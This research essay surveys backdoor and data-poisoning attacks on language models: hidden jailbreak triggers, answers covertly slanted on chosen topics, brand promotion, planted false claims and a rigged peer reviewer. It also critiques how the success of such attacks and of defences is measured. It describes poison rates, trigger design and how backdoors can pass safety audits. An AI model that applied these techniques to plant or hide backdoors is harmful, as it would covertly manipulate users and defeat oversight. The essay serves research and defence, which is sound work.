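Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, planted a jailbreak backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to show that a safety test after fine-tuning could miss the damage. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers upload training examples without seeing the model's weights. Half of their 200 examples paired a harmful request and three nonsense words with a helpful answer, and the rest paired ordinary harmful requests with refusals. They tested the model on 330 new harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

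| Version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Trigger in the request | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | No | 1.8% |
| Tuned on 100 harmful examples | No | 91.8% |
| Tuned on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals | No | 23.0% |
| Backdoored | No | 4.2% |
| Backdoored | Yes | 63.3% |

The trigger unlocked 195 more of the 330 requests. The third row helps explain how, because the model mostly refused when its training data contained both helpful answers and refusals with nothing to tell the two kinds of request apart. The nonsense words distinguished them, so the model learned both behaviours. Adding refusals to every customer's training data would give a provider some protection from ordinary tampering, but against a backdoor the same refusals mostly help conceal the attack. The results don't include the original model with the trigger, so the calculation with all four rates isn't possible,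 though three nonsense words alone are unlikely to jailbreak a model.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) gives the attacker much less control. It studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give the better answer a higher score. Then the chat model writes its own answers, and training pushes it towards those that the reward model scores highly. The attacker is one of the people who compare answers. They write harmful requests that end in a secret word and mark the more harmful answer as better, but never write the answers.

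Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the harmless answer about 73% of the time, whether or not the request contained the secret word. After they poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them), the model preferred the harmless answer 74.5% of the time without the word but only 42.5% of the time with it. When they poisoned 5%, the figure with the word fell to 28.2%, so the trigger had reversed most of the model's preferences.

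The chat model was harder to corrupt. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. When all the poisoned requests were about murder, 3% was enough, but the trigger then had limited effect on other topics. These results also depend on the developer using the same requests in both stages and on nobody checking the labels. Rando and Tramèr concede that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

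Rando and Tramèr credit the reinforcement learning stage with making the backdoor universal, meaning that it works on requests unlike those in the poisoned data. When they skipped that stage and used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, the backdoor didn't generalise. Qi and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, but their trigger worked on most of the new requests. This may be because they started from a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests, while Rando and Tramèr started from models without that training.

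Rando and Tramèr asked the chat models 224 test questions, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. They removed the trigger before scoring so that it couldn't affect the scores directly. In models trained on enough poisoned data, the scores dropped only when the trigger was present. In unpoisoned models, the trigger had no effect. They don't report the share of requests that the trigger unlocked.

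Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, later tested one of the poisoned models that Rando and Tramèr released and found a success rate of 26.9% on 208 harmful requests. The two results are compatible because the requests and measures differ. But a trigger can evidently cause a visible drop in the average score without unlocking most of what an attacker might ask for.

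### Success rates with and without the trigger

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five data-poisoning attacks on four chat models and measured success with and without the trigger. The table gives the jailbreaking results for the simplest attack, whose trigger is a single word. The last column is the poisoned model's success rate with the trigger minus the original model's rate without it, which is the comparison the refusal criterion requires.

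| Model | Original, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.05% | 35.40% | 87.88% | 66.83 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.53% | 9.09% | 90.91% | 80.38 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.12% | 36.72% | 86.87% | 52.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.47% | 57.92% | 89.80% | 5.33 |

The success rates with the trigger are within about four points of each other, but the gains range from 5 to 80 points. The original Mistral already complied with 84% of the harmful requests when asked directly, so a backdoor could unlock few more. If both rates were measured on the same requests, the trigger unlocked at least 5.33 ÷ 15.53 = 34% of those the original Mistral refused. For the larger Llama-2 model, the figure is at least 90%.

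The Mistral results also show why the poisoned model's own untriggered compliance rate is a poor baseline for this criterion. The trigger raised the poisoned model's compliance by 32 points, from 58% to 90%, but most of that gain came from requests that the original model already answered, because the poisoned model without the trigger refused more often than the original.

The baseline rates are also uncertain. For the two original Llama-2 models, the four rates with and without the trigger exactly match 4, 5, 2 and 3 successes out of 19. If the sample was that small, the true rate behind the 21.05% could easily be 10% or 40%.

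The original models are also imperfect controls, because fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a set of instructions with helpful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Some of the gain in the table may come from the same effect.

The choice of test requests can change the result as much as the choice of model. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) plants jailbreak backdoors by editing a model's weights directly, then tests them on four public sets of harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the paper's own method succeeded on 85.4% of the DAN set and 60.0% of the StrongREJECT set. The clean model already complied with 28.7% of the DAN requests and 0.3% of the StrongREJECT ones, so the backdoor added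 slightly less on DAN (56.7 points) than on StrongREJECT (59.7 points), despite the higher success rate on DAN.

An attack can also meet the refusal criterion without a working trigger. Zhang and colleagues compared several attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, whose clean version gave no harmful answers to their untriggered test requests. One attack produced harmful answers 97.6% of the time with the trigger and 98.1% without it, because it had removed the model's refusals. Another produced them 97.1% of the time with the trigger and 1.4% without. The triggered rates alone don't distinguish these two attacks, so the criterion should also require that the poisoned model still refuses when the trigger is absent.

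### Four properties of a "strong backdoor attack"

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, in *AdvBDGen*, a paper for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, define strength explicitly. They say that a "strong backdoor attack" on a chat model's safety training must have four properties:

- *Effectiveness*: the attack has a high success rate.
- *Stealth*: standard detection methods miss the backdoor.
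- *Trigger variability*: many versions of the trigger work, so a defender who finds and removes one hasn't removed the rest.
- *Easy access to variants*: the attacker can find versions that work without an impractical search.

Their attacker resembles Rando and Tramèr's, and can edit requests and swap preference labels but can't write answers. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of about 75,000 comparisons. Their triggers were paraphrases written by a language model they had trained for the purpose, so the wording differed between requests. To test the last two properties, they generated 100 variants for each of 512 test requests. On average, 40–60% of the variants set off the backdoor, compared with 10–20% of those written by a model that had only been asked to rewrite requests in an informal style.

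Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an informal style often failed as a trigger at these low poison rates, while a fixed sentence worked well. Style triggers had earlier succeeded in text classifiers, and the difference is probably due in part to the task. A poisoned classifier only has to learn to give one label, but a poisoned chat model has to learn to write a different harmful answer for every request, and an informal tone is a weak signal for learning this.

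None of the four properties concerns the payload. A backdoor that makes a model write in lower case could count as strong by this definition if it worked every time, escaped every detector and responded to thousands of easily found paraphrases. Pathmanathan and colleagues clearly don't have such an attack in mind, since their threat model specifies an attacker who wants harmful content from a model trained to be harmless. But the definition doesn't include that requirement, so someone who borrowed it without the threat model would lose the requirement.

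They do measure something they call severity, although their definition doesn't require any particular amount of it. They take a reward model trained on clean data and calculate a *poison score*:

poison score = average of (reward for the answer without the trigger − reward for the answer with the trigger)

They calculate the success rate separately because a large effect on a few requests and a small effect on all of them can produce the same average.

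The units of the score come from the way such reward models learn. Their training assumes that if two answers differ in reward by *d*, people would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 0 means that people would be equally likely to choose either answer. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that they would prefer the clean answer, and a difference of 3 means a 95% chance. The poison score therefore measures how clearly a typical rater would see the triggered answer as worse than the clean one, but not how much damage it could do. Raters might prefer a polite refusal 95% of the time to either a crude insult or a working recipe for a poison. The score can still distinguish a mildly evasive answer from a plainly harmful one, but it can't replace an account of what the answer would let someone do.

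### Deciding whether the model complied

A program can't check for one correct output when every request has a different harmful answer. Researchers mostly use three kinds of judge instead.

*Refusal keywords* are phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an", the start of "As an AI language model". A program searches each reply for these phrases and counts the reply as harmful if it finds none. *Harm classifiers* are models that score a text for toxicity or explicit material, and companies use them to moderate online content. A *language-model judge* reads the request and the reply and grades the reply against written rules. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the provider's policy and a five-point scale, and told it to explain its reasoning before scoring the reply. They then applied five judges to the replies of their backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo.

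| Judge | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective (harm classifier) | 0.3% | 2.12% |
| Detoxify (harm classifier) | 0.3% | 3.94% |
| OpenAI Moderation (harm classifier) | 0% | 7.27% |
| Refusal keywords | 5.76% | 56.67% |
| GPT-4 | 4.2% | 63.3% |

All five judges detect a change, but the highest success rate is 30 times the lowest. The classifiers do badly because they look for offensive language, and instructions for fraud or malware can be polite. They also assess the reply without the question. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the reply that it's okay "if just a few hours" is harmless on its own but not as an answer to someone who wants to leave a one-year-old at home alone.

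The keyword list counts about as many harmful answers as GPT-4 does, but partly because its mistakes cancel out. It misses harmful answers that contain an apology and counts harmless ones that don't. In one test, Qi and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model for a scientific-looking article that linked vaccines to autism. The article contained none of the listed phrases, so the keyword search counted it as harmful. But the article concluded that there was no such link, and GPT-4 gave it a 1.

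GPT-4's rate depends somewhat on the score Qi and colleagues required for success. The replies to triggered requests had an average score of 3.84. Since 63.3% of them scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.8, close to an outright refusal, so the backdoor mostly worked fully or not at all. Counting scores of 4 as successes too would raise the rate to 74% at most.

Keyword lists have a particular problem with replies that begin by agreeing and then back out. Some attacks train or edit a model to start its answer with a word such as "Sure", in the hope that the rest will follow. Often it doesn't. Yin and colleagues describe a model with one of these backdoors that received a request for ways to provoke hate crimes. It agreed to help, then listed ways to *avoid* provoking them. To count such cases, they applied both a keyword list and StrongREJECT's grading rules, which ask whether the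 reply gives real help, and subtracted one rate from the other:

fallback rate = share of replies that seem to comply, by keywords − share that really comply, by the grading rules

For the JailbreakEdit attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the real success rate on the StrongREJECT requests was 38.5% and the fallback rate was 42.6%. The success rate measured with the keyword list must therefore have been 81.1% (38.5 + 42.6), and more than half of those successes were false. A clean Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 5.9% of the same requests when the trigger was present, but the rate measured with the keyword list was 42.8%.

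The errors can also change which attack looks best. Yin and colleagues' own method had a real success rate of 60.0% on Llama-2 and a fallback rate of 13.6%, so it would score 73.6% by keywords. JailbreakEdit scores 7.5 points higher than their method by keywords but 21.5 points lower under the grading rules. Yin and colleagues had an interest in a measure that favours their method, since they designed it to prevent this kind of fallback, but the gap is too large for that interest to explain. If anything, the fallback rate understates how often the keyword list counts false successes. The rate is the keyword score minus the real success rate, so any harmful answers that the list missed would cancel out some of the false successes.

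The reverse also happens. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the model's replies to triggered requests begin with a refusal and then comply. A keyword search would count these replies as refusals, as would any judge that reads only the first few words. A judge has to read the whole reply to classify either case correctly.

Even a judge that reads the whole answer, such as GPT-4, can give a 5 to confident instructions that wouldn't work. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore differences in how much harm an answer could do, and say that assessing how realistic and practical the harms are would take experts from many fields. A success rate of 63.3% therefore means that the model tried to help with 63.3% of the requests, though some of that help may be useless.

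### Objections to the refusal criterion

A jailbreak might get the same answer from an untampered model, which would leave an attacker little reason to plant a backdoor. Yi and colleagues call jailbreaks "natural backdoors" because some of them consist of a fixed string that, like a backdoor trigger, unlocks many different requests. Their detector caught these fixed-string jailbreaks nearly as well as planted triggers.

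This objection changes the baseline more than it undermines the criterion. The clean model's response to an open request shows what an unskilled person could get. A determined attacker would use the best jailbreak available, so for them the value of the backdoor is

gain = success rate of the trigger on the poisoned model − success rate of the best jailbreak on the clean model

If a jailbreak works on 70% of requests to the clean model and the trigger works on 90%, the backdoor adds 20 percentage points, even if the clean model refuses every request made without a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues made the same argument about classifiers, where rewriting the text achieved most of what the backdoor did.

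The comparison also has to account for effort. Rando and Tramèr emphasise that their trigger works on any request without a search for the right wording, whereas a jailbreak may need many attempts. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries it 100 times on the same request will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The jailbreak eventually matches the backdoor, but the first success comes after 19 failures on average, and each failure gives the provider a chance to notice and close the account. A fair test gives both methods the same number of attempts and reports how the gap narrows as that number grows. The result will also change over time, because a provider can train a model to resist a jailbreak that has become public, while a trigger may stay secret.

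**Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals directly, so they don't need a trigger on their own private copy.** Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50% by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, and to 80.0% with 100. Without access to GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights, they raised its rate to 88.8% with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

A backdoor is useful to an attacker who wants to exploit a model that other people have approved or control. Yi and colleagues point out that a backdoored model can pass a safety audit that a model with no refusals would fail. In the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an auditor without the trigger would have seen the backdoored model give harmful answers to 4.2% of requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. The model with its refusals removed would have given harmful answers to 91.8%.

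How much the attacker gains depends on what the audited model has that a private copy lacks. It might be connected to a company's payments, and Qi and colleagues warn that a backdoored agent could carry out unauthorised transactions. Or it might be more capable than any model whose weights the attacker can download. A password that removed every refusal from a model able to break into well-defended computer systems would be far more dangerous than one that did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, even if the two had identical success rates. The objection is therefore right about small open models, which most experiments use, but weaker for models with greater capabilities or access to sensitive systems.

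**Some harmful payloads involve requests that models usually answer.** Qi and colleagues left several uses that OpenAI prohibited at the time out of their test set because OpenAI's models went along with them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 mostly agreed to diagnose patients, give legal advice and help officials with visa applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo also recommended an interest rate for a mortgage applicant. A backdoor that quietly altered any of these answers could do serious harm without unlocking requests the model refuses.

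The same problem appears in *BackdoorLLM*, where Li and colleagues also tested refusal as a payload. One trigger made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse 98.99% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.30% for the original model without the trigger. That increase of nearly 99 points is larger than any in the jailbreaking table. Yet the attack has no strength under the refusal criterion, because it makes the model refuse ordinary requests instead of answering forbidden ones.

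Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, so a trigger could satisfy the criterion by unlocking only harmless answers. For example, when asked "Who are the people getting married?", the original GPT-3.5 Turbo apologised and replied that it had no access to personal data. After Qi and colleagues removed its refusals, it answered that they were the bride and groom.

A defender of the criterion could reply that the test should apply to an honest description of the payload, not to the user's question. A model will readily suggest a diagnosis, but it would probably refuse if openly asked to give a patient a false one, so a backdoor that falsifies diagnoses would count as strong. This reply works for payloads that are plainly harmful once described. It doesn't help with a trigger that makes the model praise one company's products, because most models will write that praise for anyone who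 asks.

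## Triggers that change tone, opinion or recommendations

Some backdoors slant a model's answers on a subject the attacker cares about. When a user raises the subject, the model might criticise a politician, recommend a particular restaurant chain or praise a weak research paper. A clean model will write any of these on request, so such payloads do not meet the refusal criterion. They are also harder to measure than a jailbreak, because a clean model's answers already have a tone and its recommendations already favour well-known brands.

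### Virtual Prompt Injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, described an attack that works like an invisible addition to the user's question. The attacker chooses a topic, such as Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." If *x* is the user's question and *p* is the attacker's instruction, the poisoned model gives

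- its answer to *x* + *p*, if *x* is about the topic
- its answer to *x* alone, otherwise

The instruction never appears in the input, so a search of the service's logs wouldn't find it. The victims are ordinary users, who set off the backdoor just by asking about the topic.

To test the attack, Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca 7B, a small chat model, with questions about one topic and slanted answers. The hidden instruction was to make the tone "subtly more" negative or positive, and only when appropriate. They trained a control model on the same questions with ordinary answers. They then asked each model 200 new questions about the topic and used ChatGPT to judge whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative towards the topic.

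The poisoned model gave negative answers to 44.5% of the questions about Biden, compared with 0.5% for the control. That is about as high as this test allows, because some of the questions ask for a plain fact, such as the president Biden served under as vice president, and others ask for his achievements. When Yan and colleagues openly gave the same instruction to the more capable model that had written the slanted training answers, 44.0% of its answers were negative.

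The slant can be hard to see. In an example on the project's website, Yan, Yadav and Li (2024) show the poisoned model answering a question about Biden and gun violence. The answer describes him as a long-standing advocate of gun control and lists the measures he has proposed, then adds that many critics think the measures are inadequate and that he hasn't done enough. The judge rated the answer negative but still gave it 7 out of 10 for quality.

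Across all the questions about Biden, GPT-4 rated the control model's answers 7.1 for quality on average and the poisoned model's 5.3, so automatic scoring can detect that something is wrong. Yan and colleagues read the answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. That is their impression, and a test with ordinary users might give a different result.

### Can an answer that anyone could request be an attack?

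These payloads are arguably weak because a clean model will behave in much the same way if asked. When Yan and colleagues openly asked the clean control to be more positive about Biden, 92.0% of its answers were positive, compared with 93.0% for the backdoored model.

But the attacker wants other people to read these answers. A user who asks for a hostile profile of a politician knows it will be one-sided and can discount it, whereas one who gets the same profile after asking a neutral question has no reason to. Similarly, newspapers label paid articles because readers judge an advertisement differently when they know who paid for it. The attack violates a protection for the user rather than the provider's limits on the model.

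A better test for this kind of payload is whether users would object if they knew who had shaped the answer and why. Most people would object to a secret campaign against a politician, but few would mind a trigger that switched the model to British spelling. The test is less precise than counting refusals, because people will disagree about some cases, but it separates covert influence from a harmless change of style.

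The model's own builder can also be the attacker, for example by presenting a partisan chatbot as neutral. Selling it openly as partisan would not be an attack, because it would deceive nobody. Yan and colleagues mention the possibility of a dishonest developer in a footnote. They suggest that such a developer would prefer a backdoor to a hidden instruction in the system prompt, because users can sometimes trick a model into revealing its prompt, and an outsider who reviewed the logs would see the instruction.

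A single slanted answer is less harmful than usable help with a weapon, and probably does very little. The danger comes from the number of people who ask, and from decisions, such as a vote or a purchase, that a slight influence can change.

### Measuring a shift

The numbers in this example are invented. A poisoned model and its clean control each answer the same 200 questions about a politician. Of the control's answers, 20% are negative, compared with 65% of the poisoned model's. The effect of the poisoning is

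65 − 20 = 45 percentage points

and not 65, because about 20% of the answers would have been negative anyway. With 200 questions for each model, the margin of error is about 9 points either way.

The 45-point increase is a net figure. The control gave 40 negative answers and the poisoned model gave 130. If 10 of the control's 40 stopped being negative, then 100 others must have become negative, and the poisoning changed 110 answers instead of 90. Comparing the two models question by question would show how many answers changed.

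The next table shows the subtraction for Yan and colleagues' results. Each row gives the share of answers with the tone the attacker wanted.

| Topic and direction | Clean control | Control, asked openly | Poisoned model | Shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden, negative | 0.5% | 8.5% | 44.5% | 44.0 |
| Biden, positive | 78.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 15.0 |
| OpenAI, negative | 4.0% | 29.5% | 72.0% | 68.0 |
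| OpenAI, positive | 86.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 10.5 |
| Abortion, negative | 8.5% | 26.5% | 32.0% | 23.5 |
| Abortion, positive | 34.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 38.5 |

The attack with the highest success rate, 97.0%, had the smallest effect. The control was already positive about OpenAI in 86.5% of its answers, so the backdoor could add at most 13.5 points, and it added 10.5. For estimating harm, the shift in points matters more than its share of the maximum possible shift, because it reflects how many people receive a different answer.

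(The control's low rates of negative answers when asked openly are not refusals. Alpaca 7B is simply bad at following a subtle instruction, and the 13-billion-parameter version followed it better.)

Counting only negative answers misses those that change from positive to neutral. The two rows for Biden together give a rough idea of how far the answers moved. If the control's answers were 78.0% positive and 0.5% negative, then 21.5% were neutral. The share of negative answers rose by 44 points, so even if every neutral answer turned negative, at least 22.5% of all answers must have changed from positive to negative.

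The shift measures how much the attacker influenced the answers, so it is useful for judging an attack but not for judging whether a model is biased. There is no correct share of negative answers about a politician, and a control that is positive 78% of the time is hardly neutral, so some readers might find the poisoned model more balanced.

**Spillover.** Researchers can't remove Biden from a question about Biden the way they can delete a planted word, so they need similar questions about something else for comparison. Suppose, in the invented example, that 18% of the control's answers about a different politician are negative, compared with 28% of the poisoned model's. The poisoning has then made the model 10 points more negative about someone it wasn't meant to affect, and only 45 − 10 = 35 points are specific to the target. The attacker still gets the full 45 points on the chosen topic,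 but the spillover gives a defender more chances to notice the attack.

Yan and colleagues wrote 200 such questions for each comparison topic and reported little effect on the answers. They also planted a backdoor meant to insert a fixed line into Python code. The line appeared in 39.6% of the Python answers and 3.0% of the answers to questions about Java.

**The judge's errors.** Subtraction removes some of a judge's mistakes but not all of them. Suppose that the judge recognises 90% of negative answers and wrongly calls 10% of the others negative. It would report 26% for the control and 62% for the poisoned model, a shift of 36 points instead of 45. In general,

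reported shift = true shift × (share of negative answers recognised − share of other answers wrongly called negative)

so random mistakes make an attack look weaker than it is. The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both models. It fails if, for example, the judge is harsher on long answers and the poisoned model writes longer ones. A judge may also have its own sympathies, and read criticism of one politician as hostile and the same criticism of another as fair. Swapping the names in a sample of answers and scoring them again would reveal this.

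### An attack by the model's builder

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that Yan and colleagues had left in a footnote, in which the attacker builds the model. The attacker fine-tunes a public model to slant its answers, perhaps for ideological reasons, and offers it for download on a site such as Hugging Face. The attacker doesn't have to hide the poisoned examples, so the poison rate can be as high as 100%. The victim chooses models by their score on a standard test, suspects a backdoor without knowing the trigger, and tries to remove it as a precaution.

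Das and colleagues score each attack on four measures:

- *Effectiveness* is how strongly the model shows the intended bias when the trigger is present.
- *Utility* is the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects.
- *Resistance* is how much of the bias survives an attempt to remove the backdoor.
- *Costliness* is how far the model's MMLU score drops as a result of the removal.

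Costliness counts in the attacker's favour if the defender can remove the bias only by ruining the model, since many defenders would then leave the bias in place.

Das and colleagues measured effectiveness by asking GPT-5-nano to score each answer's negativity from 0 ("no negativity") to 10 (hostile, derogatory or harmful), then dividing the score by 10. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat on Yan and colleagues' questions about Biden, OpenAI and abortion, with poison rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU.

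The five attacks compared use two kinds of trigger. In three of them, the topic alone triggers the bias. Virtual Prompt Injection uses slanted answers written by GPT-4. The other two use slanted answers from Llama itself, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with preference training, which teaches the model to prefer the slanted answers to its normal ones. In the remaining two attacks, CBA and EmbedX, the question must also contain particular words, such as "honestly" or "btw".

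They then applied two defences. *CROW* fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from layer to layer, because triggers tend to cause sudden jumps. *CleanGen* runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces any word that the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. The table shows the averages for attacks meant to make the model more negative.

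| Attack | Negativity | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU | MMLU after CROW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Same, with longer training answers | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
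| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Virtual Prompt Injection was the most effective attack and did not measurably lower the MMLU score. Das and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 wrote better training answers than Llama could. The "longer training answers" in the second row are ordinary answers followed by slanted ones. Das and colleagues say the longer answers had little effect on most attacks, but for abortion they raised the average score for Virtual Prompt Injection from about 0.23 to 0.49.

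CROW barely reduced the bias from Virtual Prompt Injection and sometimes made it worse. With the longer answers and a poison rate of 100%, the negativity score for Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after the defence. For abortion, CROW usually removed most of the bias, so the averages in the table don't show how much the results varied by topic.

CleanGen brought the score for every attack close to the original 0.13 and left MMLU at about 0.46. (Das and colleagues print MMLU averages of about 0.24 for two of the attacks, but the individual scores all lie between 0.44 and 0.48.) CleanGen needs two models in memory at once, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computing resources required. The test conditions were ideal for it, because the trusted model was the original Llama that the attacker had started from. A defender who has that model could use it instead, unless the attacker's version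 does something useful that the original can't.

The drop in MMLU after CROW may not come from removing the backdoor, because CROW might damage any model, including a clean one. The baseline of 0.46 is the same before and after the defence, so it appears to be the score of a model that never went through CROW. To measure how much of the drop comes from removing the backdoor, researchers would have to apply CROW to a clean model and compare the two drops.

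High effectiveness scores can also come from broken models. The highest in the experiment, 0.61, came from preference training on Biden with 5% poisoned data. That model scored 0.21 on MMLU, below the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. With supervised fine-tuning, the effectiveness score for OpenAI rose from 0.14 at a poison rate of 50% to 0.58 at 100%, where the training set contained no ordinary answers. The model trained at 100% may have learned to be hostile about everything. None of the four measures would detect this, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure tone and the bias tests cover only the target topics. Yan and colleagues' comparison questions would have been a useful fifth measure.

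### Why the positive attacks seemed to fail

Das and colleagues also tried to make the model more positive, with little effect. Virtual Prompt Injection lowered the average negativity score from 0.13 to 0.11, and preference training raised it to 0.15. They explain that the original model was already positive, which left little room for change, and that the positive training answers seem to have been harder to learn. For Biden, the model's perplexity was 7.24 on the positive training answers and 5.39 on the negative ones, meaning the positive ones were less predictable for the model.

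A third possible explanation is that the scale measures only negativity, so a neutral answer and a glowing one can both score 0. Even a backdoor that turned every balanced answer into an advertisement would lower the average by at most 0.13. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and found that, for abortion, the positive attack produced a larger shift than the negative one (38.5 points compared with 23.5). They used a different model, so the two experiments don't strictly conflict, but concluding that flattery is hard to plant would require a scale that runs from hostile through neutral to flattering.

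The judge's instructions also don't name a topic. An answer about gun deaths may sound grim without being hostile to Biden, and an answer that attacks Biden's opponents is negative in tone but favourable to him. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the sentiment *towards* the topic. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may be biased by an answer's length or towards its own style, and recommend checking its scores against human ratings.

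### Recommendations, false claims and peer reviews

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language-model agent to write poisoned examples for several other payloads. One payload makes a model name a particular brand when a user mentions a type of product. They tested this payload on Llama-3.1-8B with 200 poisoned examples and, unusually, also measured how often a clean model named the brand.

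| Phrase in the question | Brand | Clean model | Poisoned model | Shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fast food | McDonald's | 33.44% | 96.8% | 63.4 |
| AI company | Apple | 28.61% | 94.7% | 66.1 |
| electric car | Tesla | 35.91% | 93.2% | 57.3 |
| sportswear | Nike | 28.53% | 91.6% | 63.1 |
| coffee shop | Starbucks | 26.15% | 95.4% | 69.3 |

The clean model names brands such as McDonald's much more often than it would by picking at random, because they are famous. It names McDonald's a third of the time, so Li and colleagues are wrong to describe the clean rates as no better than random guessing. An attack that promoted an unknown company would start from a rate near zero and could have a larger effect, though it might also be harder to plant.

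The baseline matters for defences too. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the poisoned model still named McDonald's 73.47% of the time, down from 96.34%. Subtracting the clean rate of 33.44% from both figures shows that just under two-thirds of the backdoor's effect survived (40 of 63 percentage points). Without the subtraction, the surviving share would appear to be about three-quarters. CleanGen left the rate at 75.51%, a much worse result than Das and colleagues had with the same defence. Li and colleagues suspect that the planted answers are too similar to normal ones for this kind of defence to detect.

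Their success test checks only whether the brand appears in a sensible context. But a model could mention McDonald's without recommending it, for example as one of six options or as a place to avoid. **A test of product choice** should record which brand the model puts first, or which one it picks when it may name only one. The questions should also include needs that the brand doesn't meet. If someone asks for a quiet place to eat a long vegetarian dinner and the model still recommends McDonald's, the backdoor has overridden the user's interests. A tone score would miss this, because a bad recommendation can be neutral in tone.

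**False claims** have to be checked against the facts. Li and colleagues trained models to describe McDonald's as a leading AI company. With 100 poisoned examples, this worked on 95.33% of test questions for Llama, 100% for Mistral-7B and 43.73% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Unlike a tone, the claim can be judged wrong without comparing it with other models' answers. Clean models also make factual errors, so a control is still useful for measuring the background error rate. A judge also has to check that the model asserts the claim, because a search for the company's name would count answers that deny it.

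Li and colleagues' most elaborate payload is a dishonest peer review. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,247 papers and reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then fine-tuned it to recommend a "strong accept" for any paper containing a certain sentence. On 100 new papers, the sentence produced that recommendation 8% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned, and 56% of the time when 50% was.

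The planted sentence calls the study "an important milestone", so it might have influenced a clean reviewer too. That doesn't seem to explain the result, because the success rate fell to 0% at every poison rate after further fine-tuning on clean reviews. But a 0% success rate doesn't guarantee fair reviews. A planted sentence that raised a paper's rating by one point could get a borderline paper published without ever producing a "strong accept" for a mediocre one. A more sensitive measure would be the average difference in rating for the same papers with and without the sentence, compared with that difference for a clean reviewer.

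### What tone payloads reveal about dangerous ones

Researchers use changes of tone and harmless phrases for different purposes, and the purpose determines what the results mean for more dangerous attacks.

The payload is often **a harmless stand-in**. Yan and colleagues planted a line of Python that only prints "pwned!" in place of malicious code, and a program can find it with a simple search. Stand-ins are safe to publish and good for finding out whether models learn a kind of trigger at all, but they are a poor guide to how often a dangerous payload would succeed, which may depend on whether the model has learned to refuse it. Even harmless payloads can need different amounts of poisoning. Yan and colleagues changed the tone of answers about Biden by poisoning 0.05% of the training data, but the "pwned!" line began to appear only at 0.5%.

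The effectiveness of a defence can vary just as much between payloads. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tests ways of suppressing backdoors in Qwen3-8B by turning down individual features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity. One of its payloads is the phrase "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", which it classes as bias although the phrase expresses no opinion. Turning down one feature reduced the success of this payload by only 8% but that of a jailbreak by 98%. Turning down another stopped the phrase completely but reduced dangerous advice to users in a particular country by only 14%. A researcher who had tested only the phrase would have rejected the first feature and trusted the second. These backdoors also differed in their triggers and training methods, so the payload may not be the only reason for the gap.

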